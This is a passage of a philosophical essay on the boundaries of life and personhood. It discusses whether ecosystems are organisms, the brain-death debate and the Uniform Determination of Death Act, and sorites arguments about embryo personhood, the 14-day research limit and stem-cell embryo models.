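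According to American Scientist's *The Stories Rivers Carry* (2025), Macfarlane sets out to understand how a river could be alive "and therefore entitled to legal rights". But being alive is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal rights, since companies have them and dandelions do not. When people in Chennai call a river dead, they usually mean that almost nothing can live in it. They can demand clean water for the sake of the fish and the people who drink it without deciding whether the river is alive.

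If biologists came to agree that ecosystems are organisms, sentientists would not need to change their views, because a forest would still feel nothing. Callicott and Rolston would not need to either. This would matter most to biocentrists such as Taylor. Currently, they can object to felling healthy trees to thin a crowded wood, since each tree has a good of its own. If the wood were an organism, they would have to weigh those trees against the wood, which would also be a moral patient and might be better off without them.

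## Patients who are brain-dead

When a patient's brain has stopped working and a ventilator keeps the body going, doctors may have to decide within days whether the patient is alive, because what they may legally do depends on the answer. Whether a wood is an organism is a similar question, but nobody has to settle it soon.

### A beating heart without a working brain

A head injury, a bleed or a long spell without oxygen can make the brain swell until blood no longer reaches it. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, drives breathing, so a patient whose brainstem fails stops breathing. Before ventilators came into use in the 1950s, the heart stopped within minutes. A ventilator supplies oxygen, so the heart, which has its own pacemaker, keeps beating, and the kidneys, liver and gut keep working. The patient is warm and seems to be asleep.

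To diagnose brain death, doctors look for an injury that explains the coma and rule out drugs or cold, which can mimic brain death. They test whether the patient responds to anything, whether reflexes such as gagging remain, and whether the patient tries to breathe when they disconnect the ventilator and carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Patients in a vegetative state also show no awareness, but their brainstem works, so they breathe unaided and have cycles of sleeping and waking. The law everywhere counts them as alive.

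In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, its reasons included the costs of care and the new interest in transplants. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model law for US states, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must apply these tests by accepted medical standards. Britain uses a standard centred on the brainstem, but the bedside examination is much the same.

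Whether brain-dead patients are alive matters most because of the dead donor rule, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from people who have already died. Brain-dead patients are the main source of organs for transplant worldwide (Nowak 2023, *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative*). If they are alive, surgeons who remove their hearts kill them.

### The argument from integration

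The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues gave the standard defence of brain death in 1981. They held that death is the same biological event in humans and dogs, and that it happens when the organism stops functioning as a whole, even if some of its parts live on. The brain regulates temperature, body fluids, hormones, breathing and blood pressure. Without it, they argued, the ventilator only maintains a group of organs. A presidential commission adopted the same reasoning when it recommended the Act. Cahen's argument about forests also depends on whether parts that keep each other going add up to a living whole.

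Defenders also compare brain death to decapitation. If a machine kept a headless body's heart beating, hardly anyone would think the person had survived. That judgement is probably right, but it may have little to do with integration, since decapitation also destroys the mind.

### Shewmon's long survivors

The American neurologist Alan Shewmon, who had earlier accepted brain death, tested the claim that the body soon breaks down once the brain has died. In a 1998 review he found 175 patients whose bodies had lasted at least a week after the diagnosis. According to *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, 28 of them lasted more than a month, 17 more than two months and four more than a year. The longest survivor, whom *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* also describes, was a boy who fell ill with meningitis at four. His body lasted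 about twenty years, and pathologists found no recognisable brain at the autopsy.

Shewmon pointed out that, with a ventilator, tube feeding and nursing, brain-dead bodies can keep their internal state steady, heal wounds, fight infections with fevers and react to surgical cuts with stress hormones. A few children have grown and gone through puberty, and several women have carried pregnancies. He concluded that the brain improves integration that the body already has. He also compared brain-dead patients with people whose spinal cord has been cut high in the neck, who are awake but whose brains have lost most of their control over the body. Soon after the injury, some of them need more medical support than a stable brain-dead patient does. Since nobody doubts that these people are living organisms, Shewmon argued, it is hard to deny that the brain-dead patient is one.

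Long survival is rare. *Taking the pulse of brain death*, a meta-analysis covering 1,610 patients, gives a mean bodily survival of 8.0 days and a range from 1.6 hours to 19.5 years. *Somatic survival and organ donation among brain-dead patients* cites a Taiwanese study in which the heart stopped within a week in 97% of 73 patients, even though doctors continued support. But these figures do little to support Bernat's argument. If a body needed its brain to be a whole, no body could remain one for almost twenty years without it. Early collapse may also reflect damage the original injury did to other organs, and in many hospitals it reflects a decision to withdraw support.

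A better reply is that Shewmon's list contains the wrong kind of functions. Condic (2016) distinguishes coordination, which clumps of cells can achieve, from integration, in which an organism uses information from many sources to produce a response that serves the whole body. She argues that after birth, only the brain does this in humans. Yet a fever seems to fit her description, because it involves several organs, depends on circumstances and helps the whole body. Others argue that a body that relies on a machine no longer integrates itself. Nowak and Stencel (2022) answer in *How many ways can you die?* that a patient whose kidneys have failed would also die without a machine, and nobody calls that patient dead.

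According to The Hastings Center, about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how much water the kidneys retain. Read literally, the Act does not count these patients as dead, because they have not lost "all functions" of the brain. Bernat has replied that "functions" means only the brain's critical functions, but defenders of the brain-death standard had cited fluid regulation as one reason the brain matters.

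### Alive and dead at the same time

In *Organismal Superposition Problem and Nihilist Challenge in the Definition of Death* (2024), Piotr Nowak argues that both sides wrongly assume that biology has a single concept of an organism. He puts the number at about 26 and shows how they conflict by describing a meadow of aphids that all grew from one egg. On a developmental account, an organism is whatever develops from an egg, so all the aphids together are one organism, which survives when a ladybird eats one of them. On a functional developmental account, the parts must also work together, so each aphid is an organism and the eaten one has died. On an immunological account, an organism consists of parts that do not attack one another, and on the classic evolutionary account, it must be able to reproduce.

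Nowak applies these accounts to a brain-dead patient. On the functional developmental account, the patient is dead if the body is no longer properly integrated. On the immunological account, the patient is alive, because the body still fights infections. If all these accounts are equally legitimate, the same patient is both alive and dead, and removing the patient's heart both is and is not killing. Nowak calls this the "organismal superposition challenge", after Schrödinger's cat. As with viruses, more laboratory evidence would not help, since the accounts differ on what evidence matters.

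Nair-Collins (2024), in *Organismal Superposition and Death*, replies that biologists accept different concepts because they use them for different purposes, so not all of them need suit medicine. The evolutionary account would count an infertile adult as dead, and the immunological account would count a transplant patient with a suppressed immune system as dead. On the developmental account, identical twins are one organism, so the death of one twin would not be the death of an organism. Only the functional developmental account remains, and it leads back to the old dispute about integration. Nair-Collins also argues that counting organisms and telling whether one is alive are separate tasks. A crushed aphid, for example, is dead whether or not its sisters belong to the same organism.

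Nair-Collins's reply refutes the claim that the patient is literally alive and dead at once. Nowak hardly needs that claim. In *Death as the extinction of the source of value* (2024), he says that whether the patient is an organism has no answer until someone specifies a branch of biology. But Nair-Collins's reply does not settle how much integration is enough. Lizza (2018), in *Defining Death*, argues that what counts as being integrated as a whole depends partly on interests and values. If so, biology can rule out some answers without determining which of the rest is correct.

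### Death as the loss of moral status

Nowak then supposes that biologists agreed on one account of life. He thinks the best candidate defines a living thing as a system that produces its own parts, has a closed boundary and resists disorder. By that standard a brain-dead patient is alive, but he denies that this should decide anything about the patient's care. If an attacker destroys an adult's cerebral hemispheres, which consciousness depends on, but leaves the brainstem intact, the body can live on with feeding and care. On the biological account the attacker has killed nobody, although the victim will never be aware of anything again. Someone who suffocates a baby born without cerebral hemispheres kills an organism, but in Nowak's view that baby never had moral status. Many people would reject that view of the baby, so the first example is stronger.

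Nowak's proposal develops an idea of the American ethicist Robert Veatch, who observed that calling someone dead makes "death behaviors" appropriate, such as mourning, reading the will and taking organs. Veatch concluded that the question of who is dead is about how people should treat a body. Nowak therefore defines death, for medical purposes, as the irreversible loss of moral status. He holds that only a being that can feel or want something has moral status, so he counts a brain-dead patient as dead even if the body is a living organism.

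A biocentrist would object that a body that heals its wounds has a good of its own, as an oak does, and so still has moral status. In his 2023 article, Nowak allows for this but asks whose status it is. He follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in thinking that we are embodied minds, not organisms. On this view, the patient has died when the mind is permanently lost, and any remaining status belongs to the body. This answer is coherent, but it makes the definition of death depend on a disputed theory of what a person is, because if we are organisms, the patient is still alive.

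Nair-Collins raised a different objection in 2017. Doctors usually honour an earlier request to stop treatment if a patient with severe dementia no longer recognises the family, even if the patient now seems content. If past wishes can create duties to that patient, they can also create duties to a brain-dead patient, who would then have moral status and so be alive on the moral definition. Nowak replies that the patient with dementia can still feel, so we owe the duty to that patient directly, whereas duties about the brain-dead patient's wishes are indirect. People who think we owe it to the dead themselves to carry out their wills will not accept this reply. But by Nair-Collins's reasoning, dead people who left wills would still be alive on the moral definition, and it seems easier to deny that wishes alone confer moral status than to accept that.

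The definition also implies that patients who have permanently lost consciousness but breathe unaided are dead. No country's law accepts this, and doctors cannot reliably identify such patients, since some who seem unaware have turned out to be conscious. Nowak acknowledges a similar doubt about brain death because of Jahi McMath, a California teenager whom doctors declared dead in 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where people can refuse a brain-death diagnosis on religious grounds, and she received a second death certificate there in 2018. Shewmon believes she had become minimally conscious in the meantime. If he is right, her case is evidence against using the present tests to apply Nowak's definition, but not against the definition itself.

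Nowak raises what he calls the nihilist challenge to his own definition. If morality is an illusion, nothing has moral status, so on his definition nobody has ever been alive and nobody can die. He offers a fallback, on which death is the point at which a being stops having interests, whether or not those interests give anyone duties. This places death at the same point without assuming that there are moral facts. It also suggests that moral status was never essential to his definition, because both versions make death depend on losing the capacity to feel or want. Biocentrists would reject both for that reason.

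### The attempt to rewrite the Act

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, set up a committee to revise the Act. The committee had to decide whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and what to do about the hypothalamus. One draft would have required permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes, which is roughly what doctors already test for. A Catholic bioethics centre and the American bishops' conference objected in a joint submission that this would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB, 2023).

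That autumn the committee stopped work indefinitely. According to Scientific American, the commission feared that people's views about death were too diverse for many states to adopt a new text. *By Statute or by Common Law?*, by the committee's leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), described the effort as paused. The old wording therefore remains, and what it requires still differs from what doctors test.

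### Two families

Michigan Public's *A brain-dead woman's pregnancy raises questions about Georgia's abortion law* (2025) reports that Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse in Georgia, was about nine weeks pregnant when doctors declared her brain-dead in February 2025. Her mother, April Newkirk, said that Emory University Hospital was keeping Smith's organs working because of the state's abortion law, but the state attorney general's office said the law did not require this. Doctors delivered the baby, who weighed 1 pound 13 ounces, by emergency caesarean on 13 June, according to PBS NewsHour's *Baby delivered prematurely from brain-dead woman on life support in Georgia* (2025).

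Smith's legal death was not in dispute. Doctors treated her body as they would a living patient's for the sake of the fetus, so the argument was about the fetus and who should decide. Even so, KFF Health News' *A Brain-Dead Pregnant Woman Was Kept Alive in Georgia* reported that she "died" after doctors removed the ventilator in June, four months after her legal date of death.

In May 2026, two-year-old Annelise Camp nearly drowned in a Texas hotel pool. Texas law lets a hospital withdraw support once doctors declare a patient brain-dead, so her parents sued to stop the test for brain death and won a temporary injunction. *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reports that of the 36 facilities the hospital contacted about a transfer, 35 refused and the last wanted the test first. The family eventually moved her to Louisiana, where she died in August after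 her breathing tube was removed. For the Camps, everything they were owed seemed to depend on the test. They might have had less reason to fear it in New Jersey.

### Whether the verdict or the duty comes first

Much of this history suggests that people first decide what they owe such patients and then decide whether to call them dead on that basis. The Harvard committee wanted doctors to be able to stop treatment and take organs lawfully. When critics showed that many donors did not meet the Act's test, the draft revision of the Act changed the test rather than medical practice. In New Jersey, whether a brain-dead patient is legally dead depends on whether the patient had a religious objection. Nowak makes this order explicit by defining death in terms of what others owe. None of this shows that calling these patients dead is wrong, since people can have practical motives for a true belief.

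However, the biological evidence has convinced some people that brain-dead patients are alive, including Shewmon, who used to think they were dead. Some who hold this view conclude that surgeons must stop taking organs from brain-dead donors. Others, such as the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Robert Truog, would give up the dead donor rule and still allow donation if the patient had consented.

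Miller and Truog disagree with the opponents of donation about why killing is wrong. If killing is wrong because it deprives someone of a future they could experience, a brain-dead patient has nothing left to lose, and Shewmon's evidence does not affect what the surgeon may do. If it is wrong to kill any living human being, whatever their condition, the surgeon's duties depend on whether the patient is biologically alive. If the patient is alive, their signed consent to donate would not make the operation permissible.

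## Human embryos and whether a vague boundary can carry moral weight

An early human embryo is alive by almost any definition. Its cells take in nutrients, repair themselves and divide, and the egg and sperm that formed it were living cells too. People disagree about when it becomes a person, which in this debate usually means a being with the same right to life as an adult. The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued in 1973 that "human" is a biological word and "person" a moral one, so a being could be either one without being the other.

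Development has no obvious moment at which a person appears. Fertilisation takes about a day. According to Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, the embryo is a hollow ball of cells after five or six days, and around day 14 a groove called the primitive streak begins to mark out the body's main axis. About two weeks later the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finishes closing. The nerve cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start to connect in large numbers around 24 weeks and keep forming connections into childhood.

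### Two arguments by small steps

McBrayer, in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*, builds two sorites arguments out of this gradual change, on the pattern of the heap of sand. One starts with a clear case of a person and works backwards:

1. A human being is a person at the age of sixteen.
2. If a human being is a person at one moment, that human being was already a person a moment earlier.
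3. Repeating step 2 often enough leads to the conclusion that this human being was a person at conception.

The other starts with the fertilised egg and works forwards:

1. A human being is not a person at conception.
2. If a human being is not a person at one moment, that human being is still not a person a moment later.
3. Repeating step 2 often enough leads to the conclusion that this human being is not a person at the age of sixteen.

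If a moment is one second, each argument takes more than 500 million steps, and no step looks like the place to stop. Yet together the arguments imply that everyone is both a person and not a person at every age from conception to sixteen.

Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller published arguments of this kind in 1998, starting from a 21-year-old. They held that a vague word is useful in moral debate only if somebody can make it precise or solve the sorites paradox, and they thought nobody could do either for "person". Secular Pro-Life's *The Sorites Paradox as it Pertains to Personhood* summarises why they thought precision was impossible. If the test is physical, such as the number of cells, someone can always ask what difference one more cell makes. If it is non-physical, such as human dignity, no measurement can show whether a fetus has it. They concluded that "any moral decisions that rest on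 the concept of personhood will be incoherent", and that people should stop basing the abortion debate on the status of the fetus.

McBrayer replies that by this reasoning people would have to give up many words they need. One unkind remark to a child is not abuse, and adding one more never seems to make the difference, but some parents do abuse their children verbally. A safe speed does not become reckless with one extra mile per hour, but some people do drive recklessly. "Competence" is just as vague, and we rely on it to decide who may make their own choices. Kerckhove and Waller try to limit how far their argument applies by saying that people can stipulate what counts as a book or a table. McBrayer answers that if stipulation does not remove the paradox for persons, it does not remove it for books either.

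Vague words such as "abuse" can be useful in moral debate. People who disagree about where abuse begins still agree that beating a child is abuse and that a mild rebuke is not. In the abortion debate, however, one side regards the fertilised egg as clearly a person and the other as clearly not one. Because they disagree about an end of the scale as well as its middle, the dispute would continue even if each side specified to the second when a person begins to exist.

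### What to do with a borderline person

McBrayer also argues that each of three leading theories of vagueness can guide decisions about borderline persons, though philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

Degree theory says that a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Suppose "this is a person" is false of a fertilised egg and true of a newborn about 23 million seconds later. If its truth rises evenly in between, each statement of the form "if it is a person now, it was one a second ago" falls short of full truth by one part in 23 million. Each shortfall is too small to notice, but together they lead from truth to falsehood. On this view, a borderline person has a moral claim that grows as "this is a person" becomes truer. The philosopher Norman Gillespie argued in 1977 that an embryo has a minimal right to life, and that a fetus near birth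 has a much stronger right, though still weaker than its mother's.

Kerckhove and Waller object that someone would still have to decide which rights go with being half a person. McBrayer replies that rights need not be all or nothing, which is plausible for rights that others weigh against their own interests. But degree theory is about truth, and we need a further moral premise to get from "it is half true that this is a person" to "this has half a person's moral claim." For example, someone might regard seventeen-year-olds as borderline adults without wanting to give them half a vote.

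Epistemicism, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, says that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, one of the 500 million steps is false, and a non-person becomes a person within a single second. When it is unclear whether something is a person, the advice is to be cautious. McBrayer imagines someone who plans to demolish a building that is empty all winter and full of people all summer. People move in on some unknown day in spring, so a spring demolition would be an unnecessary moral risk. Similarly, if a fetus is clearly not a person in the first three months and clearly is one in the last three, people should be careful in between.

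The owner can wait until the next winter, though, and lose only time. If a pregnant woman waits, her pregnancy moves closer to the clear cases, and continuing it may be a great burden to her. So caution gives her a reason, but doesn't show that it outweighs her other reasons. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson reports the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau's more general objection that epistemicism implies implausibly many moral truths that nobody could ever know. Hawthorne (2022) argues that recent objections to an epistemicist view of moral vagueness fail.

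According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, people have never given vague words exact meanings. Each vague word has many acceptable ways to make it precise, called sharpenings. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. It is then neither true nor false that a borderline being is a person, and no hidden fact gives people a reason for caution. McBrayer suggests that moral standing could depend on the proportion of sharpenings on which a being counts as a person. A being that qualifies on 500 out of 1,000 would then have more moral standing than a being that qualifies on a single sharpening.

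That proportion depends on which sharpenings are acceptable, and supervaluationists have no satisfying account of which ones are. If "from conception" and "from birth" are both acceptable, the whole of pregnancy is indeterminate. Asgeirsson also reports the worry that theories of this kind let people resolve a moral problem by changing how they use a word, when a real solution would need reasons. This worry is serious for abortion, because a parliament could announce that it will use "person" from the twentieth week onwards without showing why a fetus should have a stronger claim in that week than in the week before.

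### Schwartz's proof that nobody can be moral

In 1999 the philosopher Stephen Schwartz argued that vagueness makes it impossible to be moral. His proof uses two principles that most moral philosophers accept in some form. The principle of equality requires treating individuals alike if they are the same in every morally relevant respect, and the principle of differential treatment requires treating them differently if they are not.

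Almeida (2005), in *Is It Impossible to Be Moral?*, sets out the proof with three individuals. A is a normal adult, C is an embryo, which Almeida takes to be a clear case of a non-person, and B is somewhere in between.

1. B is no different from A in any respect relevant to being a person, so people must treat A and B alike.
2. B is no different from C in any respect relevant to being a non-person, so people must treat B and C alike.
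3. Therefore people must treat A and C alike.
4. But A is a person and C is not, so people must treat A and C differently.

Nobody can obey both 3 and 4. Schwartz thinks that all moral properties are vague, so he expects the same conflict everywhere in ethics.

Almeida argues that the mistake is in steps 1 and 2, which rely on treating "not false" as "true". If B is a borderline case, it is not false that B is a person, and it is also not false that B is a non-person, so each step sounds acceptable. But the principle of equality applies only if it is *true* that two individuals are morally the same, and on that standard at least one step fails whatever B is. If B is clearly a person, step 1 holds but step 2 fails, because C is not a person. If B is clearly a non-person, step 2 holds but step 1 fails, because A is a person. If B is borderline, both steps fail, because B differs from A, who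 is clearly a person, and from C, which clearly is not.

On this account, B is at most a near-person, and equality does not require treating near-equals equally. Almeida gives the example of two workers, Smith and Jones. If Smith is almost as efficient as Jones, justice does not require their employer to pay them the same.

The boundary between clear persons and borderline persons is itself vague, as Almeida acknowledges, so Schwartz could run the proof again with a B who falls on that boundary. The same reply would still work, because a B who is not clearly a clear person still differs from A. But if every such difference calls for different treatment, people would need more gradations of treatment than any hospital or court could provide. Almeida allows that people may treat persons and near-persons alike for convenience. The reply therefore shows that the two principles are consistent,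 but not how to treat B.

### Acorns, oaks and conception

Many opponents of abortion reason that human development is continuous, that any line after conception would be arbitrary, and that the fetus is therefore a person from conception. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson answered in 1971 that an acorn also develops continuously into an oak, but it does not follow that acorns are oaks. Robert George and Patrick Lee, replying to a later version of the comparison, argue that people value oaks for features that acorns lack, such as size and beauty, whereas human beings matter because of the kind of being they are. This is a reason to think that embryos matter, but it does not depend on continuity, so it does not answer Thomson's objection.

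Thomson doubted that anyone could draw a good line in fetal development, and thought a fetus probably becomes a person well before birth. But in her main argument she grants, for the sake of discussion, that it is a person from conception. She asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. The violinist is a person, yet Thomson thinks it would be permissible to disconnect him. If she is right, abortion is permissible in many cases, whatever the status of the fetus. The argument does not apply to an embryo in a laboratory dish, because that embryo is not using anyone's body.

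Some defenders of abortion rights think the morality of abortion depends on the moral status of the fetus. In *Abortion Rights*, a debate in print with Christopher Kaczor, the legal philosopher Kate Greasley concedes that if a fetus is a person equal in value to a born human being, abortion is almost always wrong. She holds that all human beings past a minimum threshold are full and equal persons, and that a fetus has not reached that threshold.

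*Embryo Experimentation and Sorites Paradoxes* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2004) examines the view that moral status begins at conception because no later line is principled. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but that does not mean he becomes bald when he loses the first one. Likewise, being unable to find the second at which a person begins does not show that it was the first. Defenders can say instead that conception is the safest choice, or the only clearly identifiable event. Prijić-Samaržija replies that people can often identify the period in which a change happens without identifying a moment, and can draw a line at one end of that period.

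Asgeirsson discusses a similar argument in the other direction. If abortion is permissible at one moment, it is permissible a moment later, and so on until just before birth. Because that conclusion seems absurd, opponents of abortion keep the small steps, reject the starting point, and infer that abortion is never permissible. But the same reasoning could be used to show that no driving speed is safe.

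Secular Pro-Life accepts that arguing backwards from birth one day at a time is a fallacy, and defends conception as the start of personhood on different grounds. It holds that persons are persons because of their human nature, which does not come in degrees. On this view, a severely disabled person is as much a person as anyone else, because personhood depends on the kind of being someone is and not on what they can do. Readers who dislike talk of natures may think of human DNA instead.

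This argument accounts well for the equality of people with very different abilities, and it explains why a sleeping adult is still a person. Having human DNA is not enough to have a human nature, though, because a skin cell has human DNA too. The defender has to say that the nature belongs to a whole human organism, which makes it important when that organism begins. Fertilisation takes a day, so even this boundary is slightly vague, though far less so than one spread over nine months of pregnancy. An embryo can also split into identical twins until about day 14, as happens in roughly one in 270 pregnancies that go to term. Some philosophers infer that no individual, and therefore no person, exists before then. Others reply that a flatworm is one individual even though cutting it can produce two.

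Many embryos also die naturally. Martinez Arias and colleagues estimate that only about a third of fertilised eggs develop beyond the third week. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2008 that if embryos have the same moral status as adults, natural embryo loss is among the greatest causes of death, yet hardly anyone treats it as an emergency. This casts doubt on how firmly people believe that embryos have that status, but a high death rate cannot show that those who die had no moral status. In many past societies a large share of children died young, and those children still had moral status.

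Another argument that abortion is wrong avoids the word "person". Don Marquis argues that killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away the adult's future, and that abortion takes away a future of the same kind. Critics reply that a potential person need not have a person's rights, just as a potential president does not have a president's rights. Marquis can answer that the embryo loses a future of its own, but then he too must say when something with a future first exists, which is harder because an early embryo can split into twins.

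### Status by degrees

Gradualists hold that moral status increases as the embryo and fetus develop, so they do not need to identify a single moment when it is acquired. *A Moral Vindication of Roe v. Wade* uses this view to defend the 1973 ruling that protected abortion in the United States until 2022. Gradualism matches the common judgements that an early miscarriage and a stillbirth are different kinds of loss, and that a late abortion needs a stronger reason than an early one.

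Gradualists have to explain why status grows before birth but apparently not afterwards. If it depends on mental abilities, a ten-year-old should count for more than a newborn, and Gillespie's remark that a fetus near term has less of a right than its mother suggests that a newborn also has less of a right than its mother. Michael Tooley, who was not a gradualist, accepted that newborns have no right to life. Those who want all born humans to be equal can combine gradual growth with a threshold such as Greasley's, but they then need to defend it against critics who say that such lines are arbitrary as well as vague.

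Suppose biologists agreed that an embryo is only a cluster of living cells, not a living organism, until the primitive streak appears. The change would matter to biocentrists and to anyone who thinks that every human organism is a person, because experiments on a ten-day-old embryo would no longer kill an organism. Gradualists could ignore it, and so could sentientists, since the embryo feels nothing just before or just after the streak appears.

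### The fourteen-day limit

Lawmakers need a definite limit even if the moral boundary is vague, because researchers must know when to stop. An American government department first proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979, soon after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The law forbids researchers to keep an embryo for more than 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

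The Warnock committee described development as a continuous process in which no one part is more important than another, and did not claim to have found the moment at which a person begins. It said that a precise decision was still necessary to calm public anxiety. Day 14 was a reasonable limit because twinning is over by about then and the nervous system has not begun to form. It is also easy to check. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count to 14". Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* quotes a description of the rule as a tool of public policy that allows research while respecting different views of the embryo.

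Prijić-Samaržija distinguishes benign from malign arbitrariness. It would be malign to pick a height in the middle of the scale as the point where people become tall, since nothing favours it over a height one centimetre greater. It is benign to draw the line where doubt ends, such as at a height everyone would call tall. If an embryo's capacity to split is what matters, day 14 is a benign choice because it comes at the end of the period in which splitting is possible. One can draw the line there without believing that day 13 differs greatly from day 14.

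For decades the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, since they could keep embryos alive for only about a week. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) relaxed its own version of the rule in 2021. In November 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended changing the law. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that researchers would apply case by case to go beyond day 14, up to a maximum of 28 days. A committee of the Dutch Health Council has also recommended allowing supervised research beyond 14 days.

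On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an influential British ethics body, proposed a slightly longer limit of 30 days. Applicants would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The Council hopes the change would lead to fewer miscarriages, more successful fertility treatment and a better understanding of developmental conditions. Parliament has not changed the law.

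The reasons for choosing 30 days are partly practical. According to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, biologists call days 14 to 28 a "black box", because after that they can study tissue that women donate following a miscarriage or an abortion. The working group added two days to improve the chance of observing the final closure of the neural tube. It also considered 56 days, when most major organs have formed, but found less public support for that limit. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, Greely (2022) had already proposed a limit based mainly on when researchers need embryos, which is the first four or five weeks, rather than on what the embryo is like.

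A limit based on research need doesn't settle the embryo's status, so supporters need a separate argument that the embryo may be used until then. They point to sentience. Moris and colleagues report that many scientists place the earliest possible pain at 22 to 24 weeks and others at 12 to 18 weeks, with the first sensitivity to touch at about eight. Thirty days is a little over four weeks, well before the doubtful period begins, so by this test the new line is benign too. But 56 days might pass the same test, which suggests that the choice of 30 reflects public opinion as well as the facts about pain.

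The Nuffield Council named what scientists would learn from the extra days and kept a fixed maximum. It did not rely on the sorites reasoning, that a few more days never matter, which opponents may see in the move from 14 to 28 and then 30 days. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut makes a better objection, also in 许's report. He argues that new knowledge does not by itself justify giving up an ethical limit, and that nobody may destroy groups of nerve cells in a living person's brain for research, even with consent. The comparison is fully persuasive only to those who already give the embryo something like a person's status, but it correctly shows that usefulness cannot settle what that status is. Someone who thinks persons begin at conception already considers it wrong to destroy an embryo on day 10, and no worse on day 30.

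### Embryo models that skip the calendar

Researchers can now get stem cells to organise themselves into structures that resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. A blastoid resembles the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms in its first week. A gastruloid imitates some of an embryo's development between about days 14 and 21, but lacks the tissues that would form a placenta. Scientists can make these models in large numbers and grow them from reprogrammed adult cells, including those of patients with a particular disease.

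Counting days does not work for embryo models because, as Moris and colleagues explain, a model may skip early stages, develop at an unpredictable pace, or contain only some of an embryo's tissues. A gastruloid can resemble a 20-day-old embryo without ever having resembled a ten-day-old one. The ISSCR at first required review only for "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues. Critics showed that a model could develop morally important features without those tissues, and in 2025 the society dropped that distinction and asked for review in proportion to a model's complexity.

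Moris and colleagues propose that reviewers look at several features together:

- the stage of development that the model imitates
- how far its organs work together
- whether it could reach fetal stages
- whether it could form working neural circuits
- whether it has features that trouble the public, such as a beating heart

Researchers would set an endpoint in advance and stop well before a model might be able to feel pain. The features do not form a single scale, since a model with more organs is not always more concerning than one with fewer.

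Governments handle embryo models differently. *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026) describes Japan's 2026 guidelines, which treat present models as distinct from embryos, allow fairly flexible oversight and ban reproductive use. *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (McKay, 2026) finds no law in the United States that defines when an embryo model becomes more than a replica.

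Embryo models made from stem cells most challenge the idea that conception itself matters. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* notes that some scientists aim for a model that is indistinguishable from an embryo. If they succeeded, the model and the embryo would have the same structure and prospects, but only the embryo would have been conceived. It would be hard to give them different moral status on that ground alone. Defenders of the conception view can say that moral status depends on the beginning of a human organism, and that conception is merely the usual way for one to begin. They would then have to judge when a model is complete enough to be an organism, and their view was supposed to avoid such questions of degree.

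An embryo's potential may also fail to set it apart from all other human tissue, although the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* says it does. If scientists can turn a reprogrammed skin cell into an embryo model, and one day a model into a fetus, the skin cell has some potential too. Moris and colleagues separate active potential, which a thing can fulfil by itself in supportive conditions, from passive potential, which it acquires only through outside intervention. On this distinction the skin cell has only passive potential, but an embryo in a dish also needs somebody to place it in a womb.

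### From "person" to "alive"

McBrayer's reply to Kerckhove and Waller works equally well for "alive". A series of tiny steps from a soup of molecules to a bacterium does not show that bacteria are no more alive than the soup, or that "alive" is a useless word. Almeida's diagnosis also applies here, so even if it is not false that a virus is alive, biocentrists need not treat it exactly as they treat a bacterium.

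The advice about borderline cases transfers less well to viruses. Caution about a fetus is compelling because almost everyone agrees that killing someone who is clearly a person is terrible. People disagree about whether they owe anything even to a bacterium, which is clearly alive, so the chance that a virus is alive gives them at most a weak reason for caution. Degree theory also needs cases to be ordered from less to more. Normal embryos pass through the same stages in the same sequence, whereas the usual tests for life give conflicting results for viruses. Supervaluationism can describe this conflict well, since a virus is alive on some sharpenings of "alive" and not on others, but choosing a sharpening does not create a duty to the virus.

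McBrayer's examples, "abuse" and "reckless," also differ from "alive" because they are partly moral words, as is "person" in Warren's use. When a social worker is unsure whether a parent's conduct is abuse, it helps to ask whether it harms the child, because harm is the reason for having the word. A biologist who is unsure whether a virus is alive looks at ribosomes and metabolism, which may have no bearing on what anyone owes the virus. Biocentrists who want to settle the case on moral grounds have to ask whether the virus has a good of its own.

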